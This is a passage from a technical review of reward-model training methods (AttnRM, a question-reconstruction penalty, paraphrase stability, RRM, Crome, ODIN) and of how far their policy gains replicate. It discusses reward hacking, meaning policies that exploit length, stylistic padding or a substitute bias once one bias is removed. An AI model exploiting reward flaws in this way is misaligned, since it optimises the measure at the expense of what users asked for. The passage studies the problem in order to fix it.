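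An ablation tests whether it helps to reward attention only to relevant context. When the method rewarded attention to the whole context, its policies won 57.5% of the decided comparisons with ordinary ones on familiar prompts. This rose to 62.6% when the reward covered only segments that Llama chose as relevant, and to 63.8% when GPT-4o chose them. On unfamiliar prompts, the figures were 62.8%, 62.8% and 65.1%. Selecting relevant segments may help a little, but between 42% and 64% of these comparisons were ties, which the win rates exclude.

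Higher attention is also weak evidence that the verdict depends on the context, especially when the loss rewards attention directly. Repeating the masking experiment on the trained model would be a better check. If AttnRM works as intended, deleting the marked segments should now reduce its accuracy more than deleting other text of the same length does.

### Penalising answers that don't reveal the question

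The method of Lu and colleagues uses their decoder, which tries to reconstruct a numerical representation of the question from the answer. Let $s_c$ and $s_r$ be the reconstruction errors for the chosen and rejected answers. The new loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta + k\,(s_c - s_r)\big),$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. If ordinary training would produce a gap $\Delta_0$, the new loss produces the same probability when

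$$\Delta = \Delta_0 - k\,(s_c - s_r).$$

With $k=1$, an ordinary gap of 1 becomes 1.5 if the chosen answer's error is 0.5 lower than the rejected answer's, and 0.5 if it is 0.5 higher. The evaluator therefore learns to give lower scores to answers from which the decoder can't recover the question. The researchers don't apply the penalty during the first pass through the data, or to pairs where the chosen answer looks much less relevant than the rejected one, as a proper refusal often does.

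They trained Gemma 2 evaluators on 70,000 pairs. The nine-billion-parameter version's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. In best-of-n selection, the method raised length-controlled win rates and chose shorter answers. They also rewrote answers to be longer or slightly off topic, and report that the evaluator still preferred the on-topic ones. This directly tests relevance to the question, which a general accuracy score does not.

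It is less clear how the penalty improves accuracy. Lu and colleagues argue that it should widen the gap in favor of chosen answers, because these usually reflect the question's intent better than rejected ones. But the decoder told the two apart only about as well as chance, which gives that assumption little support. The decoder was much better at spotting stylistic rewrites, so the evaluator may have improved mainly because the penalty discourages padding and other stylistic features.

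The penalty is also unlikely to help much with small details in the question. The decoder's target is a summary of the whole question, and a request for a birthday cake with nuts probably has nearly the same summary as a request for one without. An almond cake would then get almost the same penalty for either request.

### Training for stability under paraphrase

In reWordBench, Wu and colleagues addressed the opposite fault, oversensitivity to wording. They trained reward models to give similar scores to paraphrases, which cut the loss of accuracy on altered Chat Hard items by roughly half. The benefit extended to kinds of alteration not in the training data. Answers selected with the new reward model won up to 59% of comparisons with answers selected with an ordinary one.

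This is useful evidence that stability matters for the selected answers, but weak evidence that the evaluator uses the question, because an evaluator that ignores the question can satisfy the same objective. In Crome's ablation, adding ties between answers and their paraphrases barely changed the Chat Hard score compared with using no ties. A developer who trains for stability therefore also needs training pairs in which the verdict should change.

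### How well the policy gains replicate

RRM is the only one of these methods that three separate groups have tested with DPO policies. The table shows how much it changed AlpacaEval 2 win rates compared with ordinary training.

| Study | Evaluator's training data | Length-controlled gain (points) | Raw gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Mixture of eight datasets | 19.0 | 2.2 |
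| Mao and colleagues | SHP | 9.0 | 2.1 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 3.8 | 1.9 |

The raw gain is small but consistent. The length-controlled gain varies fivefold, which suggests that it depends on the strength of the initial length bias. In the last study, the RRM policy wrote longer answers than the ordinary policy (3,774 characters against 3,572), and the improvement was smallest there.

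Crome's policy reached a length-controlled win rate of 59.9%, compared with 52.4% for ordinary training and 56.2% for RRM. Its raw win rate was 78.5%, only 0.8 points above ordinary training and 1.1 points below RRM. Crome did better in best-of-32 selection, where its choices beat the ordinary evaluator's in 45% of comparisons and lost in 22%.

Together, the experiments make it likely that these methods produce somewhat better policies, but they don't show that greater sensitivity to the question is the reason. A cleaner experiment would compare evaluators trained on three kinds of extra pairs, equal in number and matched for answer length: ordinary pairs, pairs with random mismatches, and pairs in which changing a detail of the question reverses the preference. If only the third kind improved policies on requests where a detail decides which answer is better, question use would be the most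 plausible explanation.

### When removing one bias exposes another

Lamparth and colleagues reported in May 2026 that removing one bias from a reward can redirect optimisation to another. In the previous section's imaginary basil example, a bonus stops the policy from producing the history essay, but the policy then overuses the freezer answer.

The results for ODIN show how hard such effects are to predict. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, removing length from the reward improved the length-controlled win rate by nearly 15 points. When Srivastava and colleagues tried the same method, the length-controlled win rate fell from 52.4% to 41.5%, the raw win rate fell from 77.7% to 38.5%, and the answers were about half as long. Training may have exploited some other feature, or the method may have removed useful information along with the bias. The win rates can't show which explanation is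 right.

A lower score on the targeted bias is therefore not enough to show that the evaluator has been fixed. The developer also needs to train policies with the old and new evaluators, from the same starting model and for the same number of steps, and look for features that become more common in answers under the new one. People should compare the two policies' answers without knowing which evaluator was used to train each policy, and the test should include requests where a detail determines the best answer. Repeating the comparison at several points in training helps, because a replacement bias may have little effect until the policy has learned to exploit it.
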